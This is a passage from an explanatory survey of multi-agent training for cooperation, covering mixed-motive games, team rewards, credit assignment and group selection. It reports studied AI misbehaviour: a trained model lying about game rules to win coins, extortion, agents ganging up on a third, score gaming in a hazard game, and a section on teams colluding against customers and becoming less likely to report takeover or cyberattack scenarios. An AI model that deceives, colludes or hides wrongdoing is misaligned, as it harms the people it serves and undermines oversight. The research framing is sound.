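Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce cooperation if the partners vary enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen program. Each program consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the learners which kind of partner they faced, and they settled on cooperation. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity, or let the learners play only each other, they settled on defection.

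Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to agents learning to extort each other. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game. This leaves it open to extortion, in which its partner keeps the larger share but makes cooperation just worthwhile enough to continue. When the researchers froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort. When they then trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

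Baker varied the agents' rewards using a method called randomised uncertain social preferences. At the start of each training episode, the program divides the agents into random groups whose members share some of their rewards. Each agent receives noisy information about which agents share rewards, and the amount of noise varies between agents. An agent that can't tell whether another agent shares its rewards has to judge by the other's behaviour.

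Baker then tested the agents in the original prisoner's dilemma, with no sharing and no blur. They cooperated with each other and defected against a partner that always defected. Agents trained without the method always defected. The uneven information mattered, because agents that all received the same blurred version went back to defecting. Reciprocity also never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the teams. In Cleanup and Harvest, the method produced group totals comparable to those of earlier methods, but the blur made no difference.

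The experiments rewarded agents only for helping others or for their own score. In a later note, Baker says that including antisocial preferences, where an agent gains when another loses, made reputations emerge "much more stably". Baker gives no figures, but the note hints that some exposure to relative rewards may help agents learn whom to trust. A designer who used such rewards for this purpose would risk teaching agents to seek rank.

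### Carrying cooperation into another world

Baker's tests stayed within the range of rewards that the agents had seen in training. The Qwen model in *You Only Align Once* learned to cooperate from the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five whose members argue and then vote. It then moved to Sugarscape, which was a bigger change than Baker's agents faced. A larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote the example dialogues for training. The researchers kept examples in which an agent cooperated whatever the other team had done and justified this by appealing to everyone's welfare. They removed examples with reasoning based on retaliation.

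In *You Only Align Once*, placing one such "seed" agent among four unmodified teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38%, so most of the effect came from persuasion. Fine-tuning in general was not the cause, since control teams made up entirely of models fine-tuned on general reasoning cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 95.6% for all-seed teams.

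The researchers then put the model into Sugarscape without further training and instructed every agent to exploit the others. A population of 100 trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, and 85% of the agents avoided starvation, compared with 21.6% and 13% for a population of 100 unmodified agents. Because each population was uniform, this comparison doesn't show whether a few trained agents can change how the others behave. In runs with neutral instructions, adding trained agents did not consistently improve trade between unmodified agents. Those trades succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present, 30.2% when trained agents made up 40% of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half.

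The model learned to cooperate by imitation, though, not from rewards in a mixed-motive game, so the study doesn't show whether habits learned from such rewards spread as well. The researchers also trained a seed on arguments for defecting, and it cut cooperation among unmodified Llama models from 62% to 13%. Other habits learned in a mixed-motive game, including bad ones, could presumably spread in the same way.

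### The case for training on the conflict itself

Researchers mostly use mixed-motive settings to evaluate finished models. In *Same Method, Different Task*, a paper on social simulation, where language models stand in for people, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue that researchers should also train models in these settings. They argue that a model trained to predict text learns how people describe cooperation but has never had anything at stake. Cooperation is a problem only for agents whose interests can conflict, so a model has to face consequences of its own to learn to cooperate.

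They reject shared rewards for the same reason. If every agent receives the same reward, no agent can gain by defecting, so training covers only coordination. Results from Trust-and-Split support this. Models trained on summed rewards averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum, but lost to a defector by 17.5 points to 50.6. Baker makes the related argument that there is no guarantee how agents that have only seen cooperation will respond to a defector.

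Downes and colleagues' experiment is weaker support. They had 540 language-model agents draw supplies from what the instructions presented as a shared stock. In one condition, an agent went bankrupt unless it requested an average of at least 13.75 units per period. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 13.4, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt, although the program granted every request in full and no request hurt anyone else. The models seem to have responded to the description of a shared stock and missed the actual payoffs. But as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, the setting contained no dilemma because requests did no harm to others. The experiment also involved no training.

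Downes and colleagues measure success by whether a population contains conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers in roughly human proportions. That makes sense for simulating a society, but the measure would need changing for other purposes. A developer of assistants, for example, would want conditional cooperators and no free riders.

### Skilled selfishness

Mixed-motive games reward cooperation only when it increases an agent's own return. They also reward deception, threats and taking advantage of weaker partners whenever those increase it more, so a developer could remove rank-seeking and still end up with a highly capable but selfish agent.

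Piche and colleagues trained a model by ordinary reinforcement learning to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. After about 50 steps, it was winning by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment still took more than their share from unconditional cooperators, and in Split No-Comm they earned more that way (134 points) than by cooperating with each other (109.8). In the work of Weis and colleagues, agents learned extortion on the way to cooperation, and an agent that has learned extortion may use it again on a partner that can't resist.

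Agents can cooperate against another agent. Baker built a world called Oasis with three agents and enough food for two. Agents trained with randomised preferences died less often overall than selfish ones, but a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had teamed up to keep it from the food. The average score went up, so a designer who looked only at the average would have counted this as a success.

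Selfishness is still easier to manage than rank-seeking, since a selfish agent stops doing harm when it no longer gains from it. A small change to Trust-and-Split could help distinguish selfish agents from rank-seeking ones. If coins were worth nothing to the player with the losing hand and each claim carried a small fee, a selfish agent with that hand would claim none in a single round with a stranger. An agent that still claimed them would be paying to reduce the other player's score. Nobody seems to have run this test on agents trained in mixed-motive games.

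Training partners can also make exploitation less rewarding. The learner that lied to GPT-OSS-120B and the one that cooperated with an Advantage Alignment agent had the same training method and kind of reward, but only the Advantage Alignment agent retaliated. Reputation can have the same effect among many strangers. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results for 500 learners that meet at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can see each other's reputations.

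Whether the agents cooperated depended on how the system assigned reputations. One rule that worked, Stern Judging, gives a good reputation for cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a bad reputation for anything else. Another, Simple Standing, gives a bad reputation only for defecting against a good partner. A rule that marks every defection as bad led to universal defection, probably because a player who refuses to help a cheat then looks like a cheat too. Agents need to be able to punish without losing their good reputation. Even then, a reputation system can only respond to bad behaviour that it detects.

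### Thin evidence on capability

None of the mixed-motive studies reports gains on reasoning benchmarks comparable to those SPIRAL found from training on zero-sum games. Baker trained small networks that can only play their games, as did Weis and colleagues. Piche and colleagues trained language models but evaluated them by payoffs and behaviour in the three games.

*You Only Align Once* provides the clearest check of general ability. Fine-tuning changed the Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by one question out of 1,319. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model solved 83 of 164 problems both before and after. Cooperative training neither measurably harmed these skills nor improved them, but because the study used imitation, it can't show what a model would learn from playing for reward.

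Mixed-motive play could build capability. Baker cites the hypothesis that social dilemmas helped drive the evolution of intelligence, since animals living in groups have to keep track of allies and cheats. Bargaining with a partner that may be lying also seems closer to useful work than Kuhn poker does. But the training signal can disappear. Once two agents always defect, or settle into stable cooperation in a simple game, every game between them goes the same way and they have nothing more to learn. Zero-sum self-play can also run out of new strategies, but evenly matched players still win some games and lose others.

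Harder environments would supply more problems but require more training. In Oasis, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and the agents still scored below agents that Baker had assigned to fixed teams. To compare mixed-motive training fairly with zero-sum play, researchers would train the same language model for the same number of steps on varied bargaining games with partners that retaliate, then test it on the same reasoning benchmarks.

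## Shared and team rewards

The greedy players in Trust-and-Split lost nothing when their partner did badly. A trainer can change that by basing part of each agent's reward on the team's result:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,s_i + \tau\,\bar{s}$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's own score, $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the whole team, including that agent, and τ is the degree of sharing. At τ = 0 each agent keeps its own score, and at τ = 1 all agents receive the same number.

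This is the formula for *U* with a negative *a*. The agent's own score also enters the team average, so in a team of *n* its weight is 1 − τ + τ/*n*, and the average of the other agents' scores has a weight of τ(*n* − 1)/*n*. With five agents and τ = 0.5, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which makes *a* about −0.67. No τ between 0 and 1 makes *a* positive, so the formula never rewards an agent simply for lowering a teammate's score.

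*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma that shows the effect of sharing rewards. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 5. The table lists one agent's reward at three values of τ.

| τ | Both cooperate | Only this agent cooperates | Only its partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
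| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without sharing, the agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. With sharing, cooperating changes its reward by 3τ − 1, so when τ > 1/3, cooperating is always better and the dilemma is gone. At τ = 1, the two agents have a common task.

When agents are rewarded with the team's average payoff, the same cooperative act earns an agent less in a larger team. If an agent cooperates in a team of *n*, lowering its own payoff by 1 and raising one teammate's by 5, the average rises by only 4/*n*.

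| Team size | τ above which cooperating pays | Gain from cooperating at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Rewarding each agent with the team's total score instead of its average would multiply the gain from a helpful action by *n*, the number of agents, but it would also multiply the random variation by *n*, so the agent would learn no faster. If the agents' scores vary independently, averaging divides one agent's effect by *n* but divides the noise only by the square root of *n*. An agent in a team of 100 therefore needs about 50 times as many episodes as an agent in a pair to detect that an action helped.

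### Free-riding

An agent free-rides when it contributes little and collects its share of what the others earn. If the shared reward accounts for every agent's effort, no agent gains from free-riding, because the lost output lowers its own reward too. But often one agent bears the whole burden of an effort and receives only a fraction of the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this case, which the economist Bengt Holmström analysed for human teams.

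In Malenfant's game, an agent can answer its own question for 0.35 points, or skip it and pay a fee to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's case. In one version, scripted partners ensured that uncovering the hazard was worth exactly 1 point to the team. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 in total, so the team gains, but the agent gains only if its share of the team's point exceeds 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and it sometimes wrote that the other agent's safety came first. These results show that whether some current models help depends on the exact size of their share, but they don't show what team rewards do in training, because these are finished models responding to payoffs in a prompt.

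Agents can also free-ride without any incentive to do so, because they have failed to learn. Du and colleagues explain that when one agent earns the reward while another acts unhelpfully, both receive the same reward, so training also reinforces the unhelpful action. An untrained agent with a skilled partner may therefore collect high rewards for doing nothing useful. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports such "lazy agents" in teams of language models and traces them to the training loss in a multi-turn version of GRPO. Its remedy includes a measure of each agent's influence inspired by the Shapley value, which is a member's average contribution across the possible line-ups of a team.

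A team's score can rise without its members helping one another. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the score in the hazard game. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid to uncover a hazard fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

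### Paying for the difference an agent makes

The classic remedy for poor credit assignment is the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without the agent:

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

Suppose three crews fight a fire, and the team's reward is minus the number of cells that burn. With all three crews, 20 cells burn, so under a shared reward each crew receives −20. A simulator then replays the fire without crew A, and 32 cells burn. Crew A's difference reward is −20 − (−32) = 12. Crews B and C were wetting the same cells, so removing either one changes nothing, and each receives 0, a sign that its effort is redundant. If B then goes elsewhere, more cells will burn in the next replay without C, and C will be rewarded for preventing that.

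The subtraction doesn't make the objective relative, because it compares two results for the team rather than the agent with a teammate. As with GRPO's baseline, subtracting $G_{-i}$ doesn't change which action is best, provided the agent's action can't affect $G_{-i}$.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested this with eight agents: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. The simulator can restore any moment of a fire and replay it with the same random events. Moghaddasi trained the agents with the same algorithm under different rewards and compared their burn scores, which measure how much of the map burned, weighted by how long. The score was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards, and it was lower with difference rewards in all eight pairs of runs. Difference rewards also gave lower scores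 in all eight pairs when compared with a simpler individual reward for treating cells on or next to the fire, so giving each agent its own reward was not enough to match them.

This version can still reward an agent for hindering others, though. Aircraft may not drop water within one cell of a ground crew, and the replay removes a crew's water but leaves the crew where it stands. Suppose an aircraft could save 10 cells and a crew could save only 6 of the same cells. If the crew keeps away, the team saves 10 and the crew earns nothing for them. If it moves in, the aircraft can't drop its water, so the team saves only 6, and the crew earns credit for all 6 because its position blocks the aircraft in the replay too. This is an inference from the formula, not a result Moghaddasi reports, and the incentive evidently didn't outweigh the benefits in his runs. Removing the crew's movement from the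 replay as well would give it −4 for the same move.

Exact difference rewards also need a simulator that can return to any moment, plus an extra run for every agent. COMA, a method that needs less computation, trains a network called a critic to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take. It then credits the agent with the predicted return for its chosen action minus the average across its possible actions. In Moghaddasi's test this did no better than the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's return well, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. A critic is trained only on what happened after the action the agent took, so it has to estimate the results of the other 19.

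Value decomposition instead gives each agent its own network that estimates the value of its actions, and trains these networks so that their combined output predicts the team's reward. The simplest version adds the outputs together. If the team earns 10 whenever agent A opens a door and agent B's actions make no difference, the sum fits best when A's network gives 10 for opening the door and B's network gives the same value to all of B's actions.

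A sum can't capture actions whose value depends on what others do. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that value decomposition therefore suits language models poorly, because the effect of a message depends heavily on context. A hint can help a confused teammate but mislead one who already has the right answer. The paper instead estimates each agent's contribution with little computation, often from answers the models have already produced.

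In language teams, removing an agent can distort the measure of its contribution. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tried difference rewards for agents that each describe one region of an image, and another agent that combines their findings into a report. Deleting one description gives the combining agent an input unlike any it normally sees, so the difference partly measures how well that agent handles the omission. Where a task allows it, a trainer can instead score contributions directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) does this for discussions, rewarding the part of a message that shares useful information separately from the part that asks for it.

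### When nobody sees the help

All these methods have trouble when the reward for a helpful action comes late and the action leaves no visible trace. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) uses a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives a further 1.0 if both doors are open. To get the larger reward, whichever agent uses the key first has to drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key on the floor can't tell whether the other agent dropped it or nobody has touched it yet.

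An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so selfishness doesn't stop agents from earning the joint reward. Yet every algorithm in the first test ended up earning it less often than agents acting at random. Three value decomposition methods and COMA did worst. Their agents almost stopped dropping the key and also lost most of their individual rewards. Dropping the key helps only if the agent has already opened its door and the other agent then finds the key and knows how to use it. This rarely happens early in training, so agents that drop the key usually just lose it.

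Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Telling them their own last action helped only the simplest learners, which trained separately with a plain policy gradient (a basic method that makes rewarded actions more likely). With that information, they could connect the reward to having dropped the key earlier. Their success still varied a lot between runs until Malenfant and Richards added a correction for the way the joint reward shifts as policies change. A widely used algorithm with a shared critic, one value decomposition method and COMA still failed.

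The agents were small networks with limited memory and no way to communicate. Language models could agree to leave the key, or remember having left it, and Malenfant and Richards expect communication and longer memory to make the problem easier. But plenty of useful work has the same structure, such as leaving shared files in good order for a colleague who never learns who did it.

### Sharing only part of the reward

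Because the problem gets worse as τ rises, a trainer can start with little sharing and add more later. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at a video game between two teams of five. Its developers used the mixing formula above and called τ "team spirit". They wanted the agents to end at τ = 1, since only the team can win, but began at 0.3 so that each agent would get a clearer signal while it learned to move and fight. At 0.3, an agent's own score had a weight of 0.76 in its reward, compared with 0.2 at full sharing. In a second, simplified training run, team spirit had reached only 0.8 by the time the agents matched the original's skill, so they didn't need full sharing to reach that level.

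Radke and colleagues found that a little selfishness can be better than none, even as a permanent setting. They trained six agents in Cleanup, where someone has to leave the apples to clean the river. Entirely selfish agents did worst. With entirely shared rewards, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, for an average reward of 230.3 per agent. When 20% of the reward came from an agent's own apples and 80% from the group average, two agents cleaned and four picked, and the average rose by 33% to 305.5.

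The mixing formula suggests why. Under full sharing, an apple gives its picker one sixth of a point, the same as it gives the agents in the river. With 20% selfishness, it gives the picker a third of a point and the others 0.13. That was enough to draw two agents out of the river while others stayed. Sharing rewards mainly within pairs worked almost as well, at 299.4. The agents gained nothing from a rival's loss in either case, and each agent's *a* was −2 even with 20% selfishness. The division of labour was observed in typical runs of a single game, and the best setting would probably differ in other games.

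In these experiments every agent had the same degree of sharing. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compared uniform populations with varied ones. Instead of the mixing formula, they gave each agent a target for how reward should divide between itself and the others, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent should get everything, at 45° it should get as much as the others' average, and at 90° the others should get everything. An agent lost reward for missing its target. (An agent with a target of 0° therefore gained slightly when the others' scores fell, so these "individualistic" agents did not have a purely absolute objective.)

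Each population had 30 agents, which played Cleanup and a version of Harvest in random groups of five. Equality is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Population | Harvest, group total | Harvest, equality | Cleanup, group total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
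| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The uniform altruists earned the highest total in Harvest, but a few agents collected most of it. The rest specialized in serving the others and ignored their own apples, whichever group they were placed in. McKee and colleagues call this a form of laziness because these agents, though they worked hard, never learned to collect apples for themselves. A trainer who looked only at the group total would have picked this population.

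McKee and colleagues credit the better results to variety, but they never trained a uniform population at 75° for comparison. They tested both kinds only at 45°, where variety made little difference. The varied groups around 75° could have done better largely because they were a bit less altruistic than groups at 90°, which would agree with Radke and colleagues' findings.

### One reward for a team of language models

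Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found in *Avalon-M1* that a single shared reward can work for large language models, despite the credit problems above and even though their work on one task can run to many thousands of words. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to act as a small company. One copy plays a chief executive, which can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same weights and coordinate through a message board. The whole company receives one reward, and every word from every agent gets the same credit, with no estimate of who contributed what.

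Over training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs when it worked as a company with eight hires, and 23.8% when it worked alone. The company outscored the model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16, though it didn't help with coding. Much of the advantage came from doing more work, since a single agent allowed to write as much as the whole company recovered about four fifths of the gain, but took roughly three times as long.

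There is less danger here of an agent free-riding in the sense of never learning, probably because all the agents share one set of weights, so whatever improves one improves all. A team of models from different developers would not have this protection. Zarov and colleagues also used very large batches of training data, which average out some of the noise that a shared reward adds. They did not compare their method with one that assigns individual credit, so the company might have done even better with difference rewards.

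### Rivalry between teams

Team rewards remove any reward for finishing ahead of a teammate, and people sometimes present them as a way to get rid of relative objectives. In the earlier choice between 10 points each and 8 against 2, an agent that takes the second option loses 5 under full sharing instead of 2, because its teammate's loss now counts as well. Full sharing also discourages harming a teammate when the agent itself would lose nothing, which an absolute objective ignores. But taking a point from a teammate leaves the average unchanged, so training at τ = 1 corrects rank-seeking only when it destroys points.

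When two teams play against each other, the relative objective compares teams rather than individual agents. OpenAI Five's developers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from every agent's reward. At τ = 1, each agent therefore maximised its own team's average reward minus the other team's, which is *U* with *a* = 1 applied to teams. Both teams could earn reward at once, for example by collecting gold, but after the subtraction a team gained by giving up 2 points if that made the enemy lose 5. This makes sense in a game that only one side can win. It also means that the agents learned cooperation and rivalry together, so a developer can't assume that only the cooperation will carry over to other work.

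Putting agents into teams doesn't by itself make them hostile to outsiders. Radke and colleagues divided 25 agents into five teams and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each agent shared rewards only with its own team and could see which team its partner belonged to. Four partners in five came from other teams, so defecting would have earned more reward even if agents couldn't tell the teams apart, and it earned still more against a known outsider. Yet almost every agent learned to cooperate with outsiders too. Radke and colleagues suspect that the habit spread from games between teammates, where cooperating was reliably rewarded. The habit faded when cooperating meant a larger loss of reward. The main difference from OpenAI Five is that this experiment didn't reward one team for another's loss.

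### Collusion against the people served

A team-average reward gives no weight to anyone outside the team. Suppose four agents working for a customer can each gain 1 point by taking a shortcut that loses the customer 10. The team's average rises by 1, so training reinforces the shortcut. An agent that reports it lowers its own reward and its teammates'. Agents that cooperate better will also be better at hiding what they did, so the cooperation skills that team rewards build could harm the people the agents serve.

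Zarov and colleagues provide some evidence on this. During team training, they tested their model in three scenarios where agents could take control from humans, join a cyberattack or sign a doctored safety report. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99% refused to sign. But the agents became less likely to tell humans what was going on. Reporting stayed down in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios but recovered in the safety-report scenario.

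Silence about wrongdoing would let collusion succeed, although an agent that keeps quiet hasn't itself colluded. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate this cause. A copy of the model trained on individual rewards might also have stopped reporting. They plan to try rewarding reporting directly.

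The usual reply to the objection is that the trainer decides who is in the team and can include the customer. If the customer's result enters the average as a fifth member's score, the shortcut changes the average by (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2, and training discourages it. This works only if the customer's score has enough weight. If a shortcut lowers the customer's score by 3, the average still rises by 0.2, and in a larger team the agents' combined gains could outweigh more serious harms to the customer. A safer version leaves out the agents' own scores and rewards the whole team only for the customer's result.

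Even then, training rewards the measure of the customer's result, and the agents may be able to influence that measure. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* were rewarded for pleasing their audience and became more deceptive in most cases. Zarov and colleagues' training, like the game experiments above, summed or averaged only the agents' own rewards, so none of these experiments tests the reply. A direct test would train two copies of the same team, one with a separate score for the user in its reward and one without, and compare how often members of each team report a teammate's misconduct when reporting lowers the agents' scores.

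## Selecting among groups instead of individuals

A team reward changes what agents learn during an episode, but the trainer still has to decide which agents to copy afterwards. If the trainer copies the individuals that collected the most, teammates compete with each other again. Multilevel selection acts on groups as well as on the individuals within them, so an agent can spread because its group did well, even if a teammate outscored it.

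Biologists have argued about group selection for decades. *The cancellation effect at the group level*, by Akdeniz and van Veelen, describes opinions ranging from the view that it is a key ingredient of human evolution to the view that it has no useful role in psychology. Part of the disagreement is about how often the right conditions occur in nature. That part matters less for AI, because a trainer can create those conditions on purpose.

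### Change between groups and change within them

The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 for how selection changes the average of a trait, and soon extended it to populations divided into groups. For groups of equal size, whose members copy themselves exactly, it reads

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(W_g, Z_g) + \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Cov}_g(w, z)]$$

Here *z* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, so $\bar{z}$ is the share of cooperators and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that share. Each agent leaves *w* copies, and $W_g$ and $Z_g$ are the averages of *w* and *z* in group *g*. The covariance between groups is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more copies per member. The average covariance within groups is negative when cooperators leave fewer copies than the defectors in their group.

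Suppose there are two groups of ten. Every agent leaves 2 copies plus 1 for each cooperator in its group, including itself if it cooperates. Each cooperator also leaves 2 fewer because helping takes effort. A cooperator gets back only 1 of the 2 copies it gives up, so it would leave more copies by defecting.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
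| Copies per cooperator | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Copies per defector | 10 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Cooperators after | 64 of 84 (76.2%) | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 68 of 120 (56.7%) |

The cooperators' share falls within each group, but their overall share rises because the group with more cooperators grows faster. In Price's equation, the covariance between groups is 0.72 and the average covariance within groups is −0.32. Dividing each by the average of 6 copies per agent shows that selection between groups raises the cooperators' share by 12 percentage points, while selection within groups lowers it by 5.3.

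This gain depends on the groups being very different. If the trainer shuffled a large, evenly split population into random groups of ten, the number of cooperators per group would vary only by chance. Cooperators would then gain 3.3 points between groups and lose 7.5 within them, so their share would fall.

The other condition is that the trainer copies whole groups. In the example, each agent left copies according to its own score, so defectors could benefit from their neighbours. If the trainer instead copies groups in proportion to their average score, all members of a group leave the same number of copies, and the cooperators' share no longer falls within groups. Their overall share then rises to 62% in the two-group example, and it rises by 3.3 points even in the randomly shuffled population. Experiments on flour beetles support this. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*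 reports that Wade selected randomly formed groups for larger or smaller populations and succeeded in both cases, while selecting individuals did not work.

Both conditions are hard to meet in nature. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small, their members are close relatives, few individuals move between groups, and no survivor of a failed group joins another. Many biologists think this combination is rare, but the designer of a training run can set each of these conditions.

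A trainer also has to choose which groups compete. Akdeniz and van Veelen model groups arranged in a ring, where neighbouring groups sometimes swap members, so cooperative groups tend to be next to each other. If a successful cooperative group can replace only a neighbour, it often replaces another cooperative group and loses much of its advantage.

With many groups of size *n*, the benefit that cooperation must bring, relative to its cost, is proportional to

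$$\frac{1-r_s}{1+(n-1)r_s} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1-r_s}{1+(n-1)r_s-n r_1}$$

The expression on the left applies when a group can replace any other group, and the one on the right applies when it can replace only a neighbour. Relatedness is $r_s$ between two members of the same group and $r_1$ between members of neighbouring groups. For example, if *n* = 10, $r_s$ = 0.3 and $r_1$ = 0.2, the denominators are 3.7 and 1.7, so cooperation would need to be more than twice as valuable under local replacement. In the model, $r_s$ is somewhat higher under local replacement, which offsets part of this difference. A trainer can avoid the higher requirement by letting a successful group replace any group in the population.

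### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders faced the problem with selecting individuals long before AI developers did. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop are also the most aggressive, and that they peck and sometimes cannibalise the others. Breeding from these hens can therefore lower the total number of eggs.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on its cage's performance. The table shows annual figures for the selected line.

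| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The hens survived about twice as long and laid about 30% more eggs per day, which together account for the rise in eggs per hen. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, mortality in the shared cages matched that of unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the hens' beaks.

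Muir's control was an unselected line in single-bird cages. The experiment had no line selected by individual output in the same shared cages, so the figures don't show how much better group selection did than individual selection.

A later experiment on Japanese quail provides a closer comparison. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes how breeders selected two lines for body weight while restricting access to food. In the first line, they considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own growth. In the second, they also considered the effect of its genes on the birds around it. Over 23 rounds of selection, the first line gained no weight and its deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch, while the second gained 0.52 grams per hatch. The margins of error are about half the size of these two figures, so the direction is more certain than the amount. Crediting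 each bird for its effect on others resembles a difference reward more than the copying of whole groups.

Breeders can also combine group and individual selection. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* recounts that Lush calculated how to weight a family's average against an individual's own record. When an individual's record depends mostly on luck, the family average should get more weight, because averaging cancels some of the luck. Lush's calculation assumed that animals don't affect one another, and later work added those effects. A trainer with noisy scores faces a similar choice, though nobody has worked out the right weights for trained agents.

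A hen that pecks others may gain food or space by doing so, like the agents in Gathering. Selecting whole cages works against pecking whether it comes from selfishness or spite, so the falling death rate doesn't show which one Muir bred out.

### Robot teams

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared individual and team selection in simulated robots that pushed tokens to a wall. Each population had 100 teams of ten robots and evolved for 300 generations, with 20 runs per condition. The robots in a team had either identical controllers or different ones. For each kind of team, the experimenters bred either from the best individuals or from the best teams.

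Waibel and colleagues used three tasks, one with only small tokens, one with only large tokens, and one with both. A robot could push a small token alone and earned 1 point for doing so. A large token needed at least two robots, and every member of the team earned 1 point, including those that hadn't helped.

When all the tokens were small, mixed teams bred from the best individuals scored highest, because this method tested more controllers and could select good ones directly. When the experimenters equalised the number of controllers tested, clones did equally well. Clones did best in both tasks with large tokens, scoring up to 70% higher than mixed teams when all the tokens were large.

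Selecting clones individually rather than as teams made no significant difference, which Price's equation explains. If all members of a team have the same controller, no controller can gain at the expense of a different one in the team, so the change within groups is zero. A developer who runs every agent in a team on the same weights, as Zarov and colleagues did, gets this protection automatically.

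Selecting mixed teams as a whole gave disappointing results, because a good controller could be eliminated with a bad team and a poor one could survive in a good team. In the task with both kinds of token, team selection led the robots to collect a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones, while individual selection did the opposite. But the two methods produced similar team scores because team selection improved the robots so slowly. When the experimenters credited large tokens only to the robots that had moved them, individual selection outperformed team selection in mixed teams.

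They then tested the effect of removing that individual credit. For 300 generations, each of the two robots that moved a large token earned 5 points, and mixed teams bred from the best individuals learned to collect large tokens. The experimenters then switched back to giving every member 1 point. Collection of large tokens collapsed, and the average score fell with it.

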